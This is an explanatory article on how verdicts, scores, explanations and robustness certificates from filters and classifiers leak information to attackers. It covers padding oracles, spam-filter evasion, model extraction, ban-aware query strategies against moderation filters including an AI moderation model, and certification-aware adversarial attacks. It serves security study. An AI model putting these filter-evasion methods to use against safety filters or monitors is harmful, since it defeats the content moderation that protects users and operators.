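# What safety certificates, filter verdicts and audit reports reveal to attackers

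## Verdicts, scores and reports as sources of information

Safety mechanisms work by giving answers. A spam filter blocks or delivers a message, a developer publishes its AI model's test results, and an auditor reports on an inspection. Users and regulators need these answers, but the answers also reach people who want to get past the mechanism or learn what it protects. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades as oracle attacks. Statistical agencies face a version of it whenever they publish a census, and machine learning researchers now find it in the filters and tests used on AI models.

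### The padding oracle

The standard example dates from 1998 and concerns SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic. To open a connection, a browser chose a random secret, encrypted it with the server's RSA public key, and sent it. RSA operates on very large numbers, so a standard named PKCS #1 specified how to pad a short message to full length: two fixed bytes (00 and 02), at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte to mark the end of the padding, and then the message. If the decrypted result had the wrong format, the server returned an error. Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* that an eavesdropper could use this error to decrypt a recorded message without obtaining the private key.

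An attacker who has the RSA-encrypted form c of an unknown message m can pick any number s and compute c·sᵉ mod n, where e and n make up the public key. The result is a correct encryption of m·s mod n, although the attacker knows neither m nor this product. The attacker sends the result to the server, which nearly always returns an error because the product doesn't fit the required format. Bleichenbacher estimated that one product in a few hundred thousand does fit. When the server returns no error, the attacker learns that the product begins with 00 02, which means 2B ≤ m·s mod n < 3B, where B = 2⁸⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ for a key of k bytes. Only certain narrow ranges of m satisfy this condition, and another acceptance with a different s rules out most of them. Once a single range remains, the attacker can choose s so that each further acceptance cuts it roughly in half, until only m is left.

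Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key, and his trials with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million. He ran them against his own simulated server, so they confirm the mathematics but are weak evidence about real products. For evidence about products, he relied on Hal Finney, who checked three SSL servers. One verified only the format. Another verified more but returned different alerts for different faults, which still allowed the attack. Only the third revealed nothing to the attacker. SSL did require strong authentication later in the exchange, but the server returned the error before the attacker had to authenticate anything.

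Four years later Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, found the same weakness in ordinary secret-key encryption. In the common "CBC" mode, the receiver decrypts each block and then combines it, bit by bit, with the encrypted block before it. An attacker who supplies that preceding block can therefore change any bit of the decrypted text. The attacker varies the last byte of the supplied block until the receiver accepts the padding, which almost always means that the decrypted text now ends in the byte 1, and then calculates the original byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so this takes 128 tries on average, and an eight-byte block takes 1,024.

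In both attacks the server acts as an oracle, a system that an attacker can query repeatedly and whose answers depend on a secret. A single yes or no about an encrypted message reveals very little, but the answers were enough here because the attackers chose the queries. Each query was the encrypted secret, altered in a known way, and each answer guided the next alteration. These attacks are much less dangerous when the attacker can't keep querying. In TLS 1.0, the successor to SSL, a padding error ended the session, and Vaudenay calculated that an attacker then had one chance in 256 of learning the last byte of a block before losing the connection.

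The leak has proved hard to close. A server can send the same error in every case and still take slightly longer to process a well-formed message. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* lists dozens of cryptographic libraries with such timing leaks, some with security notices as recent as 2025. The attack took a couple of hours on a mid-range laptop against two of them. According to Red Hat, a smaller time difference only raises the number of measurements an attacker needs.

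### What systems release, and to whom

A filter around an AI model is the counterpart of the padding check. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) make this comparison in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, where they argue that adding filters to a model can open new leaks, just as adding error reports to sound encryption did. Such systems also release other information, and the audiences differ considerably.

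| Release | What it contains | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer a filter or monitor gives about one input, such as allowed or blocked | The person who sent the input, and the operator |
| Score | The number behind a verdict, such as an estimated probability that an input is harmful | The operator, and sometimes customers of a filtering service |
| Refusal | A system's response when it declines a request, with or without a reason | The person who asked |
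| Certificate | A proof that a system has some property, such as a robustness certificate, which guarantees that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer | Whoever runs the classifier; researchers publish summary figures |
| Model report | A developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards, also known as a system card | Everyone |
| Audit report | An outside examiner's findings about a developer or a system | The client and sometimes a regulator; the public may get a version with passages removed |

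Verdicts and refusals overlap but are not the same. A user who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from a filter, the model's own training or a restriction on the account.

### Who attacks, and for what

An attacker may want to learn where a defence fails, such as which inputs a filter lets through, where its decision boundary (the line between what it accepts and what it rejects) lies, or which dangers a developer never tested for. Or the attacker may want to learn secret data, such as the message in Bleichenbacher's attack, a medical record in a training set, or the questions in a hidden test set. Debenedetti and colleagues make a similar distinction between their own privacy attacks and earlier work that abused system components to make a model misclassify its input. An operator can retrain a filter, which makes what an attacker learned about its weak points at least partly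 out of date, but nobody can make a disclosed record secret again.

Someone who wants to produce a harmful output, or get a harmful message to its target, mostly looks for gaps in the defences and needs only one. Verdicts and refusals are the natural source of information because any user can collect them, and public reports may suggest where to start.

The data thief wants to obtain the records in a hidden dataset, or at least to learn whether a particular record is in it. Researchers call the second goal membership inference. Debenedetti and colleagues assume that the thief can send any query and see the output, cannot see the model's internal numbers, and knows which filters the system uses and how they work. They justify assuming knowledge of the filters by arguing that secrecy about a system's configuration rarely lasts and that developers tend to pick from a few standard tools. Some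 of their attacks also work without that knowledge. They count as a side channel only what an attacker gains beyond what the model alone would have leaked.

A competitor may want to copy a filter that took years to tune, or to find out what data another company trained on. It can usually send far more queries than an individual trying to misuse the system.

The remaining attacker is a developer who wants to pass a test without deserving to, and who is also the party the mechanism exists to check. The secret is the hidden test set, the oracle is whoever grades submissions, and every published score is one of the oracle's answers.

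### Counting what an answer gives away

An answer with k possible values sorts the possible secrets into at most k groups, and the attacker learns which group holds the real one. One answer therefore reveals at most log₂(k) bits, which is one bit for a yes or no and two bits for a rating on a four-step scale. The maximum number of groups multiplies with each further query, so ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

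If a filter blocks every input with a score above some secret threshold between 0 and 1, an attacker who can prepare inputs with known scores can try 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the verdict, and keep halving the interval. After ten verdicts, the threshold lies in an interval 1/1,024 wide. Scores can reveal information much faster. A score rounded to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, or just under ten bits, so one score can carry about as much information as ten verdicts. The count of possible answers must include every difference the attacker can observe. For example, a server with a single error message but two distinguishable response times gives two possible answers.

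log₂(k) is an upper limit, and poorly chosen questions reveal far less. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith compares a password check with a system that reveals whether the secret is larger or smaller than the guess. Each wrong password rules out one candidate, so n guesses distinguish only n + 1 cases. With the second system, n well-chosen guesses distinguish 2ⁿ cases. Both systems give one-bit answers, and Smith concedes that his measure assigns the same leak to a single use of either.

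In Bleichenbacher's attack, early queries yield much less information than later ones. For a 1,024-bit key, his formula gives about 1.09 million queries to find the first three acceptances and only about 11,000 for all the halving that follows. During the early search, each query has roughly a 1 in 364,000 chance of being accepted, so it yields about 0.00005 bits on average. Later queries yield far more because the attacker knows enough to choose queries that have a real chance of being either accepted or rejected. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (García Escartín, 2026) describes how to reach the maximum of one bit per query when the attacker already knows the last three bytes of the message and the server checks only the two opening bytes. The attacker searches some 65,000 candidates on their own computer to find a multiplier for which the server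 accepts the query if the next unknown bit is 0 and rejects it if the bit is 1. If the server checks the whole format, García Escartín expects around four to six queries per bit until the attacker knows about 100 bits.

An average measure of leakage can understate the risk that an attacker learns the whole secret. Smith gives the example of a program that outputs its entire secret whenever that secret is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. By Shannon entropy, the usual average measure, about seven-eighths of the information stays safe, yet the attacker learns everything one time in eight. Smith therefore proposes measuring a leak by how much it improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. He proves that for a deterministic program and a secret whose values are all equally likely, the leak is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs. A one-bit answer doubles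 the attacker's chance, and a ten-bit answer multiplies it by 1,024.

Encryption fits this accounting awkwardly, because an RSA ciphertext and the public key together determine the message. In the strict sense no information is missing, and the message is protected by the amount of computation needed to recover it. Counting answers still works as a rough guide. If an attack needed only 20 yes-or-no answers, the attacker could run through all million or so possible series of answers without contacting the server, and test each resulting message by encrypting it. An oracle therefore adds a real threat only when it supplies so many answers that nobody could try every possible series.

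### Live answers and published documents

The discussion so far has covered live answers, which an attacker can request repeatedly. Köpf and Basin's general model of this situation expresses the attacker's remaining uncertainty about the secret as a function of the number of interactions. This number matters because the operator has some control over it, and can limit queries, close accounts, log suspicious patterns or change the filter halfway through an attack.

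Unlike a system that answers queries, a published document does not let a reader choose questions that narrow down the secret. But it may hold thousands of bits at once, it reaches every kind of attacker on the same day, and its publisher cannot take it back. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) makes the same distinction for databases, between an interactive setting, where users pose queries, and a non-interactive one, where the data holder publishes a cleaned version or a set of statistics.

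A single published total usually reveals little about the individuals in a large group. Smith gives the example of an election in which each voter picks one of two candidates at random and officials announce only the tally. With three voters, the tally raises an outsider's chance of guessing every vote correctly from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2. With six voters, the chance is still only 7 in 64 after the tally is announced. The risk grows as more totals are published. *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for the Federal Statistical Agencies* (Abowd, Alvisi and colleagues, 2017) describes what specialists call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: "overly accurate estimates of too many statistics can completely destroy privacy". The US Census Bureau was then planning several billion statistical summaries from the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues warned that outsiders might reconstruct confidential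 records from the agency's publications alone, without any live queries. They wanted agencies to set a total "budget" for privacy loss and count every publication against it, much as an operator might cap queries.

A publisher also cannot know what readers already know. Dwork and Naor imagine that a woman's exact height is secret, and that someone has heard she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little until a statistical office publishes average heights by nationality, which lets that person work out her height. They prove that for any useful release, some piece of outside knowledge is harmless alone but leads to a disclosure when combined with the release. The proof covers live answers as well as published ones. They admit that the adversary it constructs is "arguably contrived", but the proof rules out any absolute promise that a useful document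 will disclose nothing.

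## What answers from a filter reveal about its weak points

An attacker can locate a filter's decision boundary even if the filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked". The attacker needs one input that the filter accepts and one that it rejects, and can then find where the verdict changes by repeatedly halving the gap between them, as with the secret threshold described earlier. Most filters weigh many features, however, so the boundary is a surface rather than a single number. The number of queries needed depends on the shape of that surface and on whether the filter returns anything beyond the verdict.

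### A filter with 20 features

The simplest realistic filter is linear. It multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds the results, and rejects the message if the total exceeds a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ > T

Each feature xᵢ might be the frequency of some word, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker knows the features but not the weights, and the filter accepts an empty message but rejects any message with at least one feature at full strength. The attacker can send messages that contain only the first feature, each time halving the range in which rejection could begin. After ten messages, the attacker knows to within 1/1,024 the strength t₁ at which the filter starts rejecting. At that strength w₁t₁ = T, so w₁ = T/t₁. If rejection begins at 0.25, the weight is 4T, and if it begins at 0.8, the weight is 1.25T.

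With ten halvings for each of 20 features, the attacker makes 200 queries and learns every weight to about three digits. The attacker learns the weights only as multiples of T, which remains unknown. This doesn't matter, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict. The convenient assumptions aren't essential either. Any 20 boundary points are enough if none is a linear combination of the others, because each point p gives one equation, w·p = T, where w·p is the weighted sum.

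Now suppose that the filter also returns its score, and that it computes the score by logistic regression, a very common way of turning a weighted sum into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The offset β does the job of −T. Rearranging gives

ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + β

The attacker knows everything on the left, so each exact score gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns, the 20 weights and the offset β. With 21 such scores, the attacker can solve for all of them. The empty message's score gives β, and the score of a message with only feature i then gives wᵢ. The attacker can write all 21 messages in advance, and none has to lie near the boundary.

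Halving is already close to the best an attacker can do with verdicts, by the bit count used earlier. Twenty weights at ten bits each make 200 bits, and each verdict carries at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least 200 verdicts to learn all the weights.

### Reverse engineering a spam filter

An attacker rarely needs the whole filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, built this observation into their definition of reverse engineering. Their attacker can get a verdict on any message and starts with one accepted and one rejected example. The attacker also has an ideal message xᵃ, such as the most persuasive sales pitch, and a cost for departing from it:

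a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. Removing the name of the product from a sales pitch, for example, costs a spammer more than removing most other words. The lowest cost among all the messages that the filter accepts is the "minimal adversarial cost":

MAC = min a(x) over every x that the filter accepts

Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable if an attacker can always find a message at this minimum with a manageable number of queries. That number can grow only as a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. A class is k-learnable if the attacker can always get within a factor k of the minimum.

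Some filters' answers don't help an attacker choose what to try next. Lowd and Meek imagine a filter that accepts only two messages. The attacker has one and wants to find the other. Every other query returns "rejected", so the attacker can only guess, as with a password.

Lowd and Meek proved that when a linear filter's features vary continuously, an attacker can get past it at a cost as close to the minimum as desired. The attacker turns a rejected message into an accepted one by changing one feature at a time. At some step the verdict flips, which shows that the feature just changed has a nonzero weight. The attacker then adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly on the filter's decision boundary, and uses further searches to measure the weight of every other feature relative to it. Once the weights are approximately known, the lowest-cost way past the filter is to change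 only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ.

Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so an attacker can't run a binary search on a feature's value. For these filters, Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect a verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Evasion is still easy, at least when every change to the original spam counts equally. The attacker starts from a message the filter accepts and tries to undo a change, or to replace two changes with one, keeping each new version that the filter accepts. When no further step works, the message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this without fully learning the filter's weights.

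To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. They ran an optimised version of the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median successful run took about 10,000 queries and 12 changed words against one filter, and 25,000 queries and 34 changed words against the other. A dictionary of 23,000 words reduced the changes to 10 and 23 but raised the queries to 119,000 and 261,000. Over half of the successful runs came within 17% of the fewest changes possible, and none exceeded that minimum by more than 50%. The attack failed at the outset in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because no change that the rules allowed would flip the verdict.

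These are large numbers of emails to send to a test account, and the filters stayed the same throughout. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse and thought that an attacker who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries. They left open whether knowledge of today's filter would help an attacker if the operator retrains it often.

### Watermark detectors and image classifiers

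Designers of digital watermarks had faced the same problem some years earlier. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image, for instance to show that copying it is prohibited. A typical detector multiplies each pixel by the matching value in a secret pattern, adds the products, and reports a watermark if the total exceeds a threshold. This makes the detector a linear filter with one feature per pixel. In the late 1990s Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described what became known as the sensitivity attack. The attacker degrades a marked image until the detector only just responds, then alters it pixel by pixel and notes which changes flip the verdict. The attacker can use the results to estimate the secret pattern and then subtract it from the image. The number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. If the detector is inside a consumer device, its owner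 can run as many queries as they like with no operator watching.

Modern image classifiers are neural networks with curved boundaries that no short list of weights describes. Attackers can still look for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Attacks that do this using only the classifier's verdicts are called decision-based. The first was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge presented in 2018. It starts from an image that the classifier already places in a different class from the original, then makes small random moves towards the original, keeping only those that leave the verdict wrong.

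Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that this attack originally needed over 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably, and that later methods cut the number by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Several of these methods rely on the fact that a curved boundary looks almost flat from close up. One of them, HopSkipJump, takes a point on the boundary and tries small steps in random directions r₁ to rₙ. It sets zᵢ to +1 if the classifier errs after step i and to −1 if it doesn't, and computes

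δ = (1/n) Σ zᵢrᵢ

This average points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region where the classifier is wrong. The attacker has in effect estimated the weights of a linear filter that approximates the network near a single image.

In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the Boundary Attack took a median of 4,555 queries to find an alteration of a set size, and HopSkipJump took 1,752. RayS, which limits the largest change to any pixel instead of the overall change, took 328 queries to reach its own target. An image usually has around 150,000 pixel values, and mapping even a flat boundary in that many dimensions would take far more queries. These attacks need fewer for the reason Lowd and Meek gave, which is that an attacker has to find only one small alteration that works.

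### What scores add to verdicts

Model extraction means copying a model from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that let customers train a model and charge others for using it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned precise scores with each verdict. Amazon gave scores to 16 significant digits, enough to carry up to about 53 bits of information per score.

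Tramèr and colleagues used the equations above to copy logistic regression models. Across their test data sets, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. When the model returned only verdicts, an attack based on Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many. Another method repeatedly retrained a copy on the inputs where its predictions were least certain, and reached over 99% agreement after an average of 827 verdicts.

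The gap was similar for more complicated models. For small neural networks, about 5,400 queries with scores gave copies that agreed with the originals more than 99.9% of the time. With verdicts only, 108,000 queries gave 98% to 99% agreement. Decision trees don't yield equations, because they sort inputs into separate groups, each with its own fixed score. But the attacker can use the score to identify which group an input falls into, and can recover the tree's rules by varying one feature at a time and watching for the score to change.

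Tramèr and colleagues also tried the attacks on live services, using target models they had trained in their own accounts. They extracted a model that recognises handwritten digits from Amazon with 650 queries, in 70 seconds and for seven cents, and a credit-rating tree from BigML with 1,150 queries. The results suggest that withholding scores makes copying perhaps 20 to 100 times more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A copy is still valuable to someone who wants to evade a filter, because they can test any number of messages against it without contacting the operator.

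Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that commercial image-recognition services often return scores for their top few guesses. They used four attacks that rely on such scores to make a classifier mistake cats for dogs, then saved the altered images as JPEG files, as many websites do on upload. Under the best attack, 19% of the images kept nearly all of their effect, and under two of the others 2% or fewer did. An attacker who probes a classifier directly may therefore find a weak point that disappears in the real system.

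The same principle holds for the safety filters on current AI models. In *VisualJevBench*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched for image changes that would cause errors in Jev, a model that returns decisions with probabilities and can be used for content moderation. The search succeeded in 51% of cases when it used the numbers in Jev's answers and in 39% when it did not. Using the numbers also reduced the average number of queries per image from 13.6 to 7.2. This advantage is much smaller than the fiftyfold one for copying a linear model, but the tasks differ. Zeng and colleagues needed only one mistake per question, and a search for a single mistake can often succeed by trial and error.

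### Scores in email headers

Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter for organisations, wrote its scores into email headers, the technical information sent with each message, which recipients can normally display. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (a public catalogue of software flaws), someone who collected these scores could build a "copy-cat" classifier, learn from it what the filter favoured, and write malicious emails that would score well. The entry covers versions of the product up to September 2019.

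Proofpoint replied in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the research concerned MLX, a spam-detection engine that commonly runs together with a separate scoring service. This qualification is fair, because an email that does well against a copy of one engine may still fail the other checks, and the existence of a copy doesn't show how many harmful messages would have arrived. But the case confirms that the conditions for model extraction arise in real security products. The filter sorted mail as intended, but it leaked information through a number that most recipients had no use for.

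### Explanations

People affected by an automated decision often want to know the reason for it, and a score doesn't tell them. A common form of explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most. The basic version shows the gradient, meaning how much the model's output would change if each feature changed slightly. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is simply w. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that a single explanation therefore discloses the entire model. With logistic regression the attacker needs one gradient and one score from the same input:

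w = ∇f(x) / [f(x)(1 − f(x))]

The filter with 20 features, which took 200 verdicts or 21 scores, would take one query of this kind.

Milli and colleagues extended the result to neural networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each unit contributes either nothing or a weighted sum of the features. As long as the same units stay active, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient doesn't change. When the input crosses a point where one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes by that unit's weights, wᵢAᵢ, apart from the sign. The attacker can find each crossing by binary search, subtract the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other, and work out the signs at the end by solving a set of linear equations. Under some assumptions about the weights, this takes on the order of h log h queries, however many features the input has. An attacker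 who sees only the network's output would need on the order of d·h queries for an input with d features.

Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. For the same type of network on colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. Blending each gradient with those of nearby inputs, which produces cleaner saliency maps, made almost no difference to the attacker.

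The advantage comes from how much information an explanation contains. A digit image has 784 pixels, so one gradient contains 784 numbers, and copying the simplest digit model takes either one gradient query or 784 ordinary ones. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for the larger networks in the study, and hardly at all in one test where the copy had a different design from the target. Milli and colleagues were attacking a hypothetical service, since they supplied the gradients themselves.

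Later attacks require less of the attacker. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes MEGEX, which copies a target model without any data resembling its training set. Earlier attacks of this type had to estimate gradients from many predictions. MEGEX gets them from the target's explanations, and under its assumptions the copy learns exactly as it would if the attacker had the target model itself.

Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, describes what would have changed the decision, such as how much more income a loan applicant would have needed. For a filter, this reveals a point on or just beyond the decision boundary, which would otherwise take about ten verdicts to find. If the explanation gives the nearest such point in straight-line distance, it is enough to determine the whole boundary of a linear filter. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the suggested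 change is proportional to w, and its end point fixes the position of the boundary. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) develops a theory of such attacks for more general models, and notes that researchers had until then given them little attention. A spammer who received a counterfactual would not need to reconstruct the filter, because the counterfactual already describes a message that gets through.

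### The price of a rejected query

The figures so far count all queries equally. On a real platform a rejected query costs more than an accepted one, because an operator may suspend an account that keeps submitting forbidden material. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose to measure an attack by

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_rejected · c_rejected

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_rejected is the much larger additional cost of a rejection. By this measure the established attacks look poor. In the ImageNet tests, at least half of the queries landed on the wrong side of the boundary: 54% for HopSkipJump, 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack.

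Halving the search interval with each query leads to a rejection about half the time. An attacker who wants fewer rejections can start from the accepted side and move towards the boundary in small steps until the first one. If two rejections are acceptable, it is quicker to take large steps until the first, then search the last interval in small steps until the second. The same strategies solve the egg-drop puzzle, which asks for the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only one or two eggs can be broken.

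The table below shows the attacker's options against the filter with 20 features, for the same precision as before. The last column assumes that an attacker can use each account for seven rejections. Debenedetti and colleagues take this figure from Meta's published rules, under which a seventh violation brings a one-day restriction on posting.

| Method | Total queries | Rejected queries | Accounts needed |
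|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 200 | About 100 | 15 |
| Large steps, then small steps | Up to 1,280 | Up to 40 | 6 |
| Small steps only | Up to 20,480 | Up to 20 | 3 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into existing attacks and tried one on a commercial detector of "not safe for work" images, mostly nudity. The ordinary version of the RayS attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector rejected 172, while the modified version needed 311 queries, of which it rejected 79. On a platform with Meta's rules, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are calculated, because the detector was a paid service that expects such images and doesn't penalise anyone for sending them. A person could notice the alterations, although the images remained recognisably explicit.

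The trade-off was worse for attacks that limit the overall change to an image. The best of the modified attacks reduced rejections by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied the number of accepted queries by 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that such attacks may not be worthwhile against a platform that bans accounts.

Attackers also have to limit their accepted queries. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) give the example of X, formerly Twitter, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after about ten violations. An attack in which half of the queries are rejected would lose its account after about 20 posts. But an attack that makes a million accepted queries for every hundred rejected ones would use up 10 accounts through violations and about 400 through the daily limit. Their method lets the attacker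 count each rejection as c* accepted queries, and divides each search interval in the ratio 1 to c* rather than in half. If c* is 1, this is ordinary halving, and as c* grows it approaches the search in small steps. When c* is 1,000, the weighted total of queries for halving is about 2.5 times that of their search. Together with a similar adjustment to the random steps near the boundary, the method reduced the size of the alterations by around 40% for the same weighted total when c* was high.

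Bans therefore make it much harder to learn from verdicts, but they may offer no protection if the filter also returns scores. An attacker can build the 21 equations for the example filter from suitable messages that are all mild enough to be accepted, and so never trigger a ban. This doesn't apply to all models. Debenedetti and colleagues note that existing score-based attacks on image classifiers start from the forbidden image, so nearly every query is rejected. They also doubt that any security-critical system would return scores, but Proofpoint had already done so in its email headers.

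## What robustness certificates reveal

A robustness certificate proves that no change to an input smaller than a certified radius can alter the classifier's answer. It therefore covers inputs that nobody has submitted, whereas a verdict or score describes only one input. Operators want such proofs because most other defences respond to a particular attack and fail when someone invents a new one. But a certificate also tells attackers that they can skip changes smaller than the radius when searching for adversarial examples.

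### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a widely used way to produce certificates. The operator makes many copies of an input x and adds random noise to every feature of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. An existing classifier labels all the copies, and the operator returns the most common label. The noise is usually much larger than an attacker's alterations, so they have little effect on the label counts.

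Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the result of the vote cannot change within the radius

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁))

E₀ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and E₁ is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all features.

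If σ = 0.5, E₀ = 0.9 and E₁ = 0.1, then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. In an image with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, an attacker limited to a change of this size could shift one value by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each.

The proof asks what the worst possible classifier would do. Suppose there are only two labels and an attacker moves the input by a distance d. All the operator knows is that 90% of the noisy copies around the original get label A. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all classifiers that fit this fact, the most vulnerable is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the attacker's move. For that classifier, the share of copies that still get label A is

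Φ(Φ⁻¹(E₀) − d/σ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to one half. Because the worst case can actually occur, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary. An attacker could therefore use 21 exact certificates and their verdicts to recover the boundary of the earlier filter with 20 features, just as they could with 21 scores.

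For a neural network, the operator can only estimate the vote shares. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to find the most common label and another 100,000 to set a lower limit on its share, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while a prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. Their best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly labeled 49% of the test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

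### The certification-aware attack

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these radii as a search method. The attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong answer, because people and detection software are less likely to notice a small change. The wrong answer must also have a certified radius above zero, since an input exactly on the boundary has a radius of zero and might be inspected.

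In the first stage the classifier still gives the right answer. The attacker finds the direction u in which the gap between E₀ and E₁ widens fastest, and jumps the opposite way:

x_new = x − (1 + δ)·r·u

The margin δ is between 0.01 and 0.1 in the experiments. Every point closer than r gets the right answer, so a shorter jump could not produce a wrong one. The attacker computes a new radius at each landing point, then jumps again, until the answer is wrong.

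The second stage shrinks the alteration. The wrong answer has a certified radius too, and every point within it gets the same wrong answer. The attacker can therefore move almost that far towards the original input without losing the error:

x_new = x + (1 − δ)·r·v

where v is the direction from the current point to the original. The full attack also keeps the certificates from earlier points and sets upper and lower limits on the length of a step.

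Two moves are enough against a linear classifier. If r = 0.641 and δ = 0.05, the attacker first jumps 0.673 and lands 0.032 beyond the boundary. The attacker then moves back by 95% of the radius there, which is also 0.032, and finishes 0.642 from the original, very close to the minimum of 0.641. Attacking a neural network takes more steps because its boundary curves and the certificate usually understates the distance to it.

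Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on smoothed classifiers for three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They compared it with four established attacks, of which the strongest was usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated fixed-size steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Each cell below gives the figure for the certification-aware attack first, then the figure for PGD.

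| Images and noise level | Attacks that succeeded | Share of images with the smallest alteration | Median size of alteration | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 73% / 19% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 97% / 3% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 87% / 4% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 92% / 3% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 0.86 / 2.15 |
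| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 84% / 13% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 4.49 / 51.46 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 63% / 35% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 5.21 / 50.49 |

In the paper's main result, the attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size by more than 10%. The results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 support this well, since the success rates are nearly equal. The ImageNet comparison is less fair. The medians cover only successful attacks, and PGD succeeded on many images on which the new attack failed. Those images probably needed larger alterations, which would raise PGD's median. The shares in the third column must also leave out some failures, because an attack that succeeds on 52% of images can't produce the smallest alteration on 63% of all images.

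It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the certificates. On CIFAR-10, the median adversarial example lay 56% beyond the certified radius, so the radius was a fairly good guide to how far the attacker had to go. On ImageNet, the median lay 127% to 157% beyond it. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a similar gap in one image-rotation task, where harmful changes lay on average at 3.4 times the certified distance.

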